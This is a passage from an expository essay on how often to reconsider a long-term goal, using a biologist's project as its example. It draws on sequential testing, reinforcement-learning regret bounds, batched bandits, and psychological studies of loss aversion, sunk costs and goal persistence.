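The chance that the evidence will seriously mislead her is also limited. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable her results are under one hypothesis than under the other. If her project really is better by 0.2, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis is at most 1 in 20, even if she checks her results every month forever.

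The statistician Abraham Wald used this ratio in the 1940s to design a test for people who check their results continually. To keep her error rate to about 5%, she would check every month until the ratio reached 19 to 1 either way, which happens when one project is ahead by a total of about 7.4 standard deviations. This would take about three years on average, roughly half the 68 months of results that a single test on a fixed date would need to be as reliable.

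People who monitor medical trials use similar methods. For ten looks, Stuart Pocock's rule raises the threshold at each look from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.56, which brings the overall rate of false alarms back to 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts far higher and falls to about 2.1 by the tenth look. Their approach would suit the biologist, since she would need overwhelming evidence to leave in the first few months and more ordinary evidence later. But if she knows she can't hold to a high threshold in a bad month, she may still be better off looking less often.

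### Keeping a policy until the data have doubled

Computer scientists have proved theorems about how often a learner needs to revise. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which acts earn the most reward. It follows a policy, a rule that picks an act for each situation, or state. Its regret is the reward it would have earned by following the best policy from the start, minus the reward it earned.

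Many of these programs are optimistic, meaning they value each act at the highest level its record makes plausible. Acts they have seldom tried get a larger bonus, so they keep exploring. Ortner shows in *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* how this can go wrong if the program reconsiders at every step. His learner can stay in either of two states and earn a reward of 1/2 per step, or move between them and earn nothing. Each time it stays twice, the bonus for its current state shrinks enough that the other state looks better, so it moves. It therefore spends every third step moving and averages only 1/3 per step. Its regret grows in proportion to time, although it could have earned the maximum by staying in either state.

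*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) describes a program, UCRL2, that avoids this. It chooses an optimistic policy and keeps it for a whole episode. The episode ends when the program has taken some action in some state as many times during the episode as in all earlier episodes combined. If the biologist applied this rule to a single protocol, she might review it after 10 runs, then after 20, 40, 80 and so on, making seven reviews in 1,000 runs.

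*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) gives a limit of *SA*(log₂(*T*/*SA*) + 1) episodes for a learner with *S* states, *A* actions in each state and *T* steps. With two states and two actions in each, the learner would revise its policy at most 75 times in a million steps.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret is no more than

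34*DS*√(*AT* log(*T*/δ)).

Here *D* is the diameter, the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. Since the bound grows roughly with √*T*, the guaranteed loss per step falls by about half when the learner has four times as much experience.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and acts, rewards between 0 and 1, and an environment that stays the same. It also assumes that *D* is finite, so the learner can recover from any mistake. The biologist may not be able to, because her colleague may give the place to somebody else. The bound is also very loose for short periods. With two states, two acts, a diameter of 2 and δ at 5%, it is uninformative for about the first 600,000 steps, because it exceeds all the reward the learner could lose.

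If the environment may change, Jaksch and colleagues have the program discard its data and start again at steps fixed in advance. With a limit of one change, the first restarts come at steps 1, 2, 7, 16, 32 and 54. The gaps lengthen because the theorem assumes a limit on the total number of changes, so changes become rarer on average. The biologist's formula spaces reviews evenly because it assumes that her plan goes out of date at a constant rate.

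Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, argue that doubling makes programs wait too long to revise. An optimistic learner has to keep trying actions that look bad to check that they are. Each trial adds to that action's count, so the next trial has to last longer before the count doubles. In their simulations, the periods of poor performance kept getting longer even late in learning.

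Under Boone and Gaujal's rule, an episode ends when the number of times the learner has tried some act has grown by a certain fraction, and that fraction shrinks over time. If a learner has tried a doubtful act 20 times, doubling may require 20 more tries before it reconsiders. Once the fraction has fallen to 1%, it can reconsider after one. Boone and Gaujal measure the expected loss over the *T* steps after the learner leaves the best policy to explore. This loss grows in proportion to *T* with doubling but only with the logarithm of *T* under their rule, and the worst-case bound on total regret stays the same. The result holds in the long run, for nearly all environments in which the learner has to keep exploring. The learner also has to know which transitions are possible, unless every act can lead to every state.

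This suggests that the biologist can follow her usual, well-tested protocol for months between reviews, but if she tries a method that has already failed several times, she should be ready to drop it after a run or two.

### Committing to one guess at a time

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is another way to explore. The program starts with probabilities for different hypotheses about its environment. It draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities and acts as if it were true. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses a version in which the program follows the best policy for the drawn hypothesis for a whole episode, then updates its probabilities and draws again.

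*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains why drawing a new hypothesis at every step can ruin exploration, even though the learner has new data each time. In its example, the learner starts in the middle of a chain of states and has to walk *N* steps in one direction to learn anything. A learner that keeps one hypothesis walks straight to an end, but one that draws a new hypothesis at each step keeps turning round, and its chance of reaching an end in *N* steps shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer.

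*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) uses a chain that the learner can leave at any point. The right-hand end is always worth +1 or always worth −1, with equal probability. The best policy is to go all the way if the end is worth +1 and to leave at once if it is worth −1. A learner that makes a new random draw at each state goes a few steps and then leaves, which isn't best in either case. With ten states to cross, it reaches the end about once in 1,000 attempts. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) finds that in another chain, of length *N*, shortsighted methods need on the order of 2^*N* episodes to learn the best policy, while the minimum is on the order of *N*.

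Suppose the biologist is 90% confident in her project and decides each Monday whether to stay by drawing at random from her beliefs. If leaving is permanent, her chance of still being there after 52 draws is 0.4%. If she draws only once for the whole year, her chance of staying is 90%.

A learner that reconsidered continually could still reach the end of the chain if it looked ahead. At every state, it could compare its options and conclude that the information at the end was worth continuing for. However, working out the best way to explore by looking ahead usually takes too much computation, and holding one hypothesis for a while is a substitute that takes little.

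Osband and colleagues prove that regret grows at most roughly in proportion to τ*S*√(*AT*), where τ is the length of an episode. They assume that the learner knows this length in advance and that its starting probabilities match how environments really arise. The bound applies to regret averaged over those environments, so it gives no guarantee for a learner whose starting probabilities are badly wrong. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the same method, still drawing once per episode, achieves the best possible leading growth rate, even if the learner's beliefs about different parts of its environment depend on one another.

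Real projects don't always divide into episodes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has the learner keep a hypothesis for about as long as it needs to plan ahead. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) has it draw a new one with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability were 1 in 50, it would keep each hypothesis for 50 steps on average. The first approach suits the biologist better because she can keep her hypothesis until the pilot screen gives a result. Under the second, she might stop in month eleven, after doing most of the work but learning little from it.

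### How few revisions are enough

In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs she doesn't know. In a batched bandit problem, she has to make her choices in blocks and can use the results only between blocks. Clinical trials have this constraint because researchers often have to treat a whole group of patients before they see how any of them did.

*Batched bandit problems* (2015) shows that, with two options, very few blocks are enough to come close to the best worst-case regret, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to any number of options. The number of blocks needs to grow only with log log *T*, where *T* is the number of choices, so a million choices need about five blocks.

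Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, after *n* tries of two options, a learner can detect differences of about 1/√*n* in their average payoffs. If it hasn't yet ruled out the worse option, that option must therefore be only slightly worse, and the learner can use it for much longer without losing much.

| Block ends after this many choices | Largest difference it may have missed when the block began | Most it can lose in the block, roughly |
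|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 32,000 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 178,000 | 0.0056 | 1,000 |
| 422,000 | 0.0024 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 1,500 |

Over a million choices, the learner revises its choice only four times, and each block is longer than the one before. For a project of sixty months, the same method would put the reviews at about months 8, 22, 36 and 46, so the gaps after the first review would stay between about 10 and 14 months instead of growing. The theorem also doesn't guarantee much over so short a period.

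More revisions help when one option is clearly better. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), the regret over *T* choices split into *B* blocks grows with *T*^(1/*B*) log *T*, divided by the difference between the options. For a million choices, the factor *T*^(1/*B*) is about 16 with five blocks, 4 with ten and 2 with twenty. Once the number of blocks is proportional to log *T*, revising at every step instead reduces regret by at most a constant factor.

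*Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) finds that letting learners choose the dates of their revisions as results come in makes essentially no difference in the worst case for problems in which similar options have similar payoffs. This is compatible with Åström and Bernhardsson's finding that a trigger cuts the average squared error to a third. Their error drifts, so a trigger can respond when it becomes large, whereas the payoffs in these bandit problems stay the same.

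Learners with little memory need more revisions. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) proves that with *K* options and *W* bits of memory, a learner needs a number of blocks at least proportional to *K*/*W* to come close to the best achievable regret. A learner that can't store records of all its options at once has to test them a few at a time. So the biologist's notebook lets her make fewer revisions as well as remember her reasons.

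More complicated problems need more revisions too. In reinforcement learning with *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, *A Tutorial* (2025) reports that the number of policy changes needed is proportional to *HSA* log log *T*. With ten steps, ten states and five actions, *HSA* alone is 500. A five-year project can't fit that many changes of plan, so the biologist has to rely much more on what others already know.

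In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026), the environment sets the revision dates, as a grant committee might, and regret grows with a measure of how unfavorable those dates are. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026), the learner chooses how many times to revise and when, by weighing the value it expects to gain against the chance that each new policy is worse than the old one. The biologist faces a similar problem after a bad month, when the project that looks better has a 42% chance of being worse.

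### How often people see their losses

A bad month may also upset the biologist more than a good month pleases her, which psychologists call loss aversion. Suppose someone weighs a loss two and a half times as heavily as an equal gain, and can take a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The possible win adds 100 to her evaluation and the possible loss subtracts 125, so she refuses. If she judges two such bets by their combined result, she has one chance in four of winning $400, two in four of winning $100, and one in four of losing $200. Her evaluation is now 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so she accepts both. When people turn down good risks because they evaluate them one at a time, economists call it myopic loss aversion.

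Thaler, Tversky, Kahneman and colleagues (1997), in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*, tested this with students who divided money between two simulated funds. One fund behaved like bonds. The other behaved like shares, earning more on average but often losing money. Over 200 periods, some students chose every period, others every 8 periods and others every 40. Those who chose every period saw the most information, but by the end they put about 59% of their money in the bond fund, compared with 30% and 34% in the other groups, and they earned the least. A fourth group also chose every period, but the experimenters raised all the returns until neither fund ever made a loss. These students put only 28% in bonds, which suggests that losses had discouraged the first group from investing in the share fund.

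Gneezy and Potters (1997) used a simpler design in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*. In each of nine rounds, students could bet any part of a new stake. They had a two-thirds chance of losing the bet and a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times that amount, so the average gain was a sixth of the bet. Students who chose a bet and saw the result every round bet about 50% of their stakes. Those who chose for three rounds at a time and saw the combined result bet about 67%. Each time they saw a result, the first group had a 67% chance of seeing a loss, compared with 30% for the second.

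In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2005) repeated this experiment with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. The traders bet about 45% when they chose every round and 75% when they chose for three rounds at a time. This difference was larger than the one among students in the same study. In *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, a field experiment, Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) found that professional traders who saw prices less often invested a third more in risky assets.

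The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Beshears, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2017), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?*, made the task more like real investing and found that showing people combined returns didn't change how much they put into shares. The earlier results also didn't hold when the researchers changed the distribution of returns or added several days between choosing and seeing the outcome. The delay result matters for long-term goals, where outcomes may take months to appear.

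The original experiments changed both how often people saw results and how often they could act. In *Does Commitment or Feedback Influence Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Langer and Weber (2008) varied the two separately and found that the length of commitment had a strong effect and the frequency of feedback alone had a much weaker one. If the same is true of the biologist, she can keep counting mutants every week, as long as she doesn't reconsider her choice of project each time. But these experiments lasted hours or weeks and used risks that were worth taking on average. They don't show that she should take more risks, and if her project is a bad one, looking less often may keep her in it longer.

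### When experience changes the goal

So far, experience has changed only what the biologist believes about her project, but it may also change what she wants. After three years she may care less about how bacteria survive drying out and more about teaching, even though she has learned nothing that counts against the project. She can't decide whether to welcome this change by collecting more data about the bacterium.

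People seem to underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 adults how much their personalities, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected to change less than people ten years older said they had. People may remember more change than actually occurred, but for personality, the change they reported was similar to the change found in a separate survey that had measured people twice.

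In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some changes are also impossible to evaluate beforehand. Someone without children can't know what having a child will be like for her, and having one may change what she cares about. She can't simply calculate the expected value of each option, because she doesn't know how the outcomes will feel, and her values before and after may rank them differently. Good's theorem doesn't help her, because it assumes that her values stay the same.

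A person could try to bind their future self to a plan. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land in several years and wants to give it to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to, and when he is older he does. One may think she should keep her promise if his new view came from fear or comfort, but it is much less clear why his younger self should decide if that view came from years of learning how the peasants lived.

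The change in the biologist may be permanent, unlike her December slump, so waiting until January may not reverse it. She can ask whether she would have approved beforehand of how it came about. She might trust a change that came from teaching and finding she was good at it, but be suspicious of one that came from a year among people who sneered at her subject.

Even if she can't predict what she will want, she can allow for the chance that it will change. Suppose she has a 10% chance each year of losing interest in the project and leaving. She then has a 59% chance of staying for five years, so a result worth 100 that comes only at the end is worth 59 to her now. A plan that produces a finished result worth 16 at the end of each year is worth about the same, although its results add up to only 80. She therefore has reason to give up some of the final result for parts that are useful on their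 own, such as a published method or a collection of mutants that other laboratories can use.

She can also choose stages short enough that she will probably still want the result when each one ends, and keep records that would let somebody else continue. Her technician needs to know this too. She can reasonably promise him work for the next stage, but if she promises five years, she is relying on future aims she can only guess at.

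## Whether people give up goals too late or too early

If the biologist expects her interests to change, she has reason to plan in short stages. But psychologists who study how people pursue goals have mostly found that people tend to keep a goal they have chosen, even when they could do better by dropping it.

### Money already spent

The best-known evidence comes from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). The first 60 people to ask for season tickets at a university theatre expected to pay $15. Some did, and others, chosen at random, got a discount of $2 or $7. Over the next six months, those who paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, while those with a discount went to about 3.3. Everyone had the same ticket, so the price was a sunk cost. Later in the season, the price no longer made a clear difference to attendance.

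Arkes and Blumer also asked people to imagine running a company that is building a plane radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a better one. Of 48 people, 85% said they would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish the project. When another 60 people imagined that the company hadn't started such a plane, only 17% said they would spend its last million dollars on one.

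The plane is more like a long-term goal than the theatre tickets are, because the company has to decide whether to invest more. But it is a less convincing test, because the participants were spending imaginary money and may reasonably have thought that a nearly finished plane was more likely to fly than one that was only an idea.

People who had already invested in a project also estimated a higher chance of success than people who hadn't. If the £40,000 the biologist has spent makes her too optimistic, she will be too optimistic at every review, however often she holds them.

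She could ask someone else to judge the project, but the money she has spent may influence them too. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 people, using groups several times larger than Arkes and Blumer's, and found that people also change their choices because of what someone else has spent. So she should probably ask for advice before mentioning the £40,000.

The evidence is weaker when people have invested only effort. Cunha and Caldieraro reported in 2009 that effort alone made people stick with an option. The entry *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments* in FORRT's replication atlas lists one follow-up paper, in which Otto tried three times to reproduce the result and failed each time.

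### Commitment before anyone has invested anything

Sunk costs can't explain all persistence, because people also stick with goals they have only just chosen. In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) asked adults and children to help one of two groups of characters, such as hungry kittens or lost ones. Helping one group was always harder. An adult might have to click 20 times instead of 5, and a child might have to copy a more complicated drawing.

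Some participants saw both tasks before they chose whom to help. Others chose first, then learned that they had picked the harder task and could still switch. In two of the four experiments, everyone chose first, and in half of the trials they also learned that their characters no longer needed help. The table shows how often people ended up doing the harder task.

| Participants | Saw the tasks before choosing | Chose first | Chose first, then learned the problem was solved |
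|---|---|---|---|
| 56 adults | 29% | 72% | |
| 41 adults | | 71% | 43% |
| 42 children aged 4 to 6 | 29% | 70% | |
| 21 children aged 4 to 6 | | 75% | 50% |

In the first experiment, the adults who chose first had about 27 times the odds of doing the harder task. The sample was small, so the 95% range is wide, from 5.5 to 134, but even the low end is a large effect.

Chu and Schulz think a goal is rewarding as soon as someone adopts it, because the person then knows what to do and what to think about. Their experiments don't measure this reward, but they do make other explanations less likely, since participants hadn't done any work yet and could compare the tasks at a glance. The last column suggests that people weren't just reluctant to change their answer when asked about it.

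Loyalty is another possible explanation. Chu and Schulz acknowledge that someone who has offered to help the lost kittens may feel that she would be letting them down by switching. Keeping her word also takes only fifteen more clicks. And because the chosen goal always turned out to be harder, persisting was the only mistake people could make, so the experiment could not test whether people give up too soon.

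### Noticing one goal and ignoring the rest

The psychologist Eleanor Holton (not the philosopher Richard Holton), Grohn and colleagues (2024) studied longer pursuits in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. They scanned the brains of 30 people working towards a goal step by step. Along the way, participants saw how much their own goal and the alternatives were currently worth. These values changed independently, and sometimes the best choice was to abandon their progress and switch goals.

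As the participants made progress toward a goal, they took less and less notice when alternatives improved, but they still responded when the goal itself lost value. A person who compares a goal with its best alternative should be equally inclined to switch in either case. If both are worth 10, the goal ends up 3 behind whether it falls to 7 or the alternative rises to 13. The participants who persisted most also noticed least about the alternatives in a separate test of attention.

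Holton and colleagues also tested 26 patients with brain lesions. Those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low down behind the forehead, were less committed to their goals and so did better at the task. In this task at least, healthy people lost rewards by persisting too long.

These are small samples, especially for comparing one person with another. Among 30 people, two unrelated measurements will by chance show a correlation stronger than 0.36 about one time in twenty. Holton says in PsyPost's *The neuroscience behind the sunk cost fallacy* that researchers still have to establish whether the work is relevant to conditions such as ADHD, in which people often give up on goals, or OCD, in which they can persist too long.

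### What happened when a coin decided

Nobody can randomly assign people to leave their jobs, so it is hard to tell whether persistence harms them outside the laboratory. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, partly solved this problem with a website, opened in 2013, where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. One side meant making a change within two months, and the other meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. People made 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Apart from questions people wrote themselves and smaller matters such as splurging, the most common questions were about quitting a job, breaking up with a partner and going back to school.

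Levitt surveyed the participants after two months and again after six. On important decisions, people whose coin landed on change were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. After six months, they were about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. Most people would have done the same thing whichever way the coin landed, so Levitt attributes the whole difference to the 11% whose decisions it altered. Dividing 0.24 by 0.11 gives an average gain of about 2.2 points for those people.

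| Decision | Increase in the chance of changing | Estimated gain in happiness after six months | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 points | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quit a job | 7 points | 5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Break up | 16 points | 2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Go back to school | 13 points | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Start a business | 8 points | 5.3 | −5.9 to 16.4 |
| All less important decisions | 30 points | −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

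The figures for single decisions are very uncertain. The range for starting a business extends far beyond the ends of the happiness scale, so we can learn almost nothing from it. The result for all important decisions combined is more certain, but it took time to appear. After two months, the estimated gain was about 0.6, small enough that it could be due to chance.

The participants were unusual. Most had heard of the site through *Freakonomics*, the popular economics series Levitt co-writes, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also already in doubt, and some were willing to let a coin decide whether they stayed with their partner. The estimate applies only to people whose choice the coin altered, so it doesn't cover someone who is fairly content in her job or knows she has good reasons to stay.

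Many people also didn't answer the surveys. Levitt compared the answers with reports from participants' friends and relatives and found that people who had followed the coin were about 7 percentage points more likely to reply after six months. He calculates that this difference could account for 25–30% of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions.

His conclusion would suffer more if happy people were especially likely to reply when the coin had come up for change. He found no sign of this, but each group in the six-month check had at most 149 people, so he could have missed a moderate bias. The calculation also assumes that the coin affected happiness only through what people did. Someone hoping for permission to leave might have been unhappier just because she didn't get it.

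Levitt calls his results "merely suggestive" in the article. But in a press release from Oxford University Press, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he says that we would all be better off if we quit more often, and he advises people who can't decide to choose the change.

His data don't support advice that broad. Changes such as starting a business or having a child start a long-term goal rather than end one, so the experiment is more about reluctance to change than persistence. Still, the two important changes with clear gains, leaving a job and leaving a partner, both meant giving something up.

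Everyone in Levitt's experiment had already begun to reconsider. If the biologist still can't choose between her projects after a careful review in January, the result gives her a weak reason to leave, but it isn't evidence about whether she should have held the review in December.

### Why stable goals may be useful

People who lose points in a laboratory by sticking to their goals may benefit from doing so elsewhere. In their 2025 review, *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly make this case with the example of someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne.

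Her decision gives her less to think about, because she can ignore the ingredients for every other recipe. If the shop has no pasta sheets, she may drive to another shop before she considers making a curry. People are often flexible about the means and rigid about the goal in this way. Her decision also lets her housemate pick up the pasta on the way home, which would be pointless if she might change her mind by then.

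The goal may also shield her from interference by making her less likely to notice a takeaway she passes that evening, or to want what it sells. The review cites an experiment in which a reminder of a goal such as studying made people slower to recognise a word for a related temptation, such as "basketball". This is only modest support, since many experiments with such reminders have failed to replicate, and recognising a word more slowly doesn't show that someone would resist the temptation itself.

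The third benefit is motivation. A child may spend half an hour building a tower of blocks, then knock it down once it is finished. The tower is worth nothing to her, but wanting to finish it kept her practising. Adults do this too. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people may play a sport for exercise or company, but once the game starts they want to win. The biologist may get through a dull day because she wants to test her hundredth mutant, even when the question of how bacteria survive drying out feels remote. The danger is that she will keep counting mutants after they have stopped helping her answer that question.

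This explains why some persistence is useful, but not whether people persist the right amount. If the account is right, people should be more committed when alternatives are numerous or hard to investigate, when they expect temptation, and when the goal's value is abstract. Holton and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can adjust their commitment in this way.

### Leaving when progress falls below a threshold

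Some psychologists describe choosing a goal as crossing the Rubicon. People compare goals until they choose one, then stop comparing and work out how to reach it. This explains persistence well, but it doesn't easily explain how people give up.

Holton and colleagues propose that people keep checking their current goal against a stored standard, such as the progress they expected to make, instead of repeatedly comparing it with the alternatives. Animals seem to do something similar when they look for food. A bird eating berries from a bush can leave when it finds fewer per minute than it usually finds elsewhere, without inspecting other bushes first.

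The biologist could follow a similar rule by reconsidering her project if she tests fewer than six mutants a week for a month. This triggered review would depend only on her own progress, so her colleague's offer would not prompt one in an ordinary week, but she could still leave a failing project. She would still need scheduled reviews or an alert for new papers to find a better alternative.

The best-tested part of this proposal is that people respond more to bad news about their own goal than to good news of the same size about another goal. Threshold models also describe how animals decide when to leave a patch of food. It is still conjecture that people use a threshold for goals that take years, or that a separate brain mechanism handles the decision to stop. The 2024 experiment would have produced much the same results if participants had stopped looking at the alternatives, without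 comparing their progress to any standard.

In *Building Momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) suggest that people may value the goal they are pursuing by its momentum. By analogy with mass times velocity in physics, they define this as the progress a person has made multiplied by how fast she is making it.

Suppose the biologist has tested 20 mutants and is testing 5 a week, so her momentum is 100. When she has tested 60 at the same speed, it is 300. If she then slows to 2 a week, it falls to 120, which is still higher than the original 100. So people who judge their goals by momentum will tolerate a slowdown late in a project that would have worried them earlier.

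This is reasonable if she needs to test 100 mutants, because she has only 40 left. But if she learns that she has to test 300, she has 240 left. If she measures progress by the work she has done rather than the share she has completed, her momentum hasn't changed, and she may carry on when she should stop. The review lists Aenugu and O'Doherty's work among the studies in which people persisted more than was best for their rewards.

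### Monitoring helps people reach the goals they have

There is much more evidence on monitoring progress towards goals than on reconsidering them. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin et al., 2016) combined 138 experiments on almost 20,000 people, in which researchers encouraged some participants to monitor their progress towards goals such as losing weight or lowering their blood pressure. Those participants monitored themselves far more often than the comparison groups and did better by 0.4 standard deviations, which puts their average member ahead of about 66% of people in the comparison groups.

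The benefit was larger when people wrote their progress down or reported it to others. So the biologist would probably benefit from posting her weekly count of mutants on the laboratory wall.

None of this shows that she should compare her project with the safer one. Someone can weigh herself every week without asking whether losing weight is still worth the trouble. The experiments measured whether people reached their goals, so a person would count as a success even if monitoring helped her reach a goal she should have dropped. Monitoring could even keep her in a bad project, if steady progress stops her from considering what it will achieve.

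### Letting go and feeling better

Other researchers have studied how easily people give up goals. *Goal Adjustment Capacities and Quality of Life* (Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath, 2020) combined results from 31 samples of people who had answered a questionnaire about what they do when they have to stop pursuing an important goal, including whether they find it easy to reduce their effort.

People who let go of goals more easily had a slightly better quality of life. The correlation was 0.08, so letting go accounts for less than 1% of the variation in quality of life. Finding new goals had a stronger correlation with quality of life, at 0.19. Letting go was more closely related to less stress and fewer negative feelings than to more positive feelings.

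Among people at risk of depression, the relationship was reversed, and those who let go of goals more easily had more depressive symptoms. Holton and colleagues suggest that depression may lead people to give up too many goals. If so, encouraging them to give up more could harm them. But we can't tell from correlations like these whether letting go affects mood or mood affects how easily people let go.

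The questionnaire also asks about situations in which people already have to stop pursuing a goal. Someone who copes well with losing a goal may still be bad at deciding when to drop one. These results may help the biologist once she has decided to leave, particularly if she has a new project to go to, but not while she is deciding.

The same person can also give up some goals too late and others too early. The review describes an experiment in which more apathetic people carried on too long with a sequence of actions. Among young adults, more apathetic people also tend to be more impulsive. So someone might stay in the wrong job for years through inertia and, during those years, start learning three languages and quit each after two weeks.

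The experiments give better evidence that people quit too late than that they quit too early, but this is partly because of how researchers designed them. In the tasks that Holton and Chu used, switching was sometimes or always the better choice. Quitting too early is much harder to detect, because researchers have to find out what would have happened if people had kept going. There is a hint of it in data from Levitt's website. When people said they had tried to break a bad habit, their friends and relatives reported success only about a quarter of the time after six months. These reports measure how often people fail, but not how many would have succeeded if they had kept trying.

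### Nobody seems to have compared the schedules

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned people with long-term goals to continual, periodic or triggered review and then followed them for years. The closest are the investment experiments in which people saw their results or changed their bets at different intervals, but those lasted hours or weeks, and the participants hadn't chosen the goal.

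Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose researchers ask some doctoral students to reconsider their projects every month and others to do so every six months, and the better schedule improves the outcome by 0.2 standard deviations. They would need about 400 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to stop the six-monthly group from reconsidering between reviews.

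They couldn't judge the schedules by how many students finish the projects they started, because some students ought to switch. They would need a measure that counts a good change of project as a success, such as the quality of each student's work after five years or how satisfied she is with it.

Levitt's method might make this easier. Researchers could recruit people who are wondering whether to reopen a decision, and toss a coin to determine whether they reopen it now or in six months. This would randomise only the timing and leave the choice of goal to the participants.
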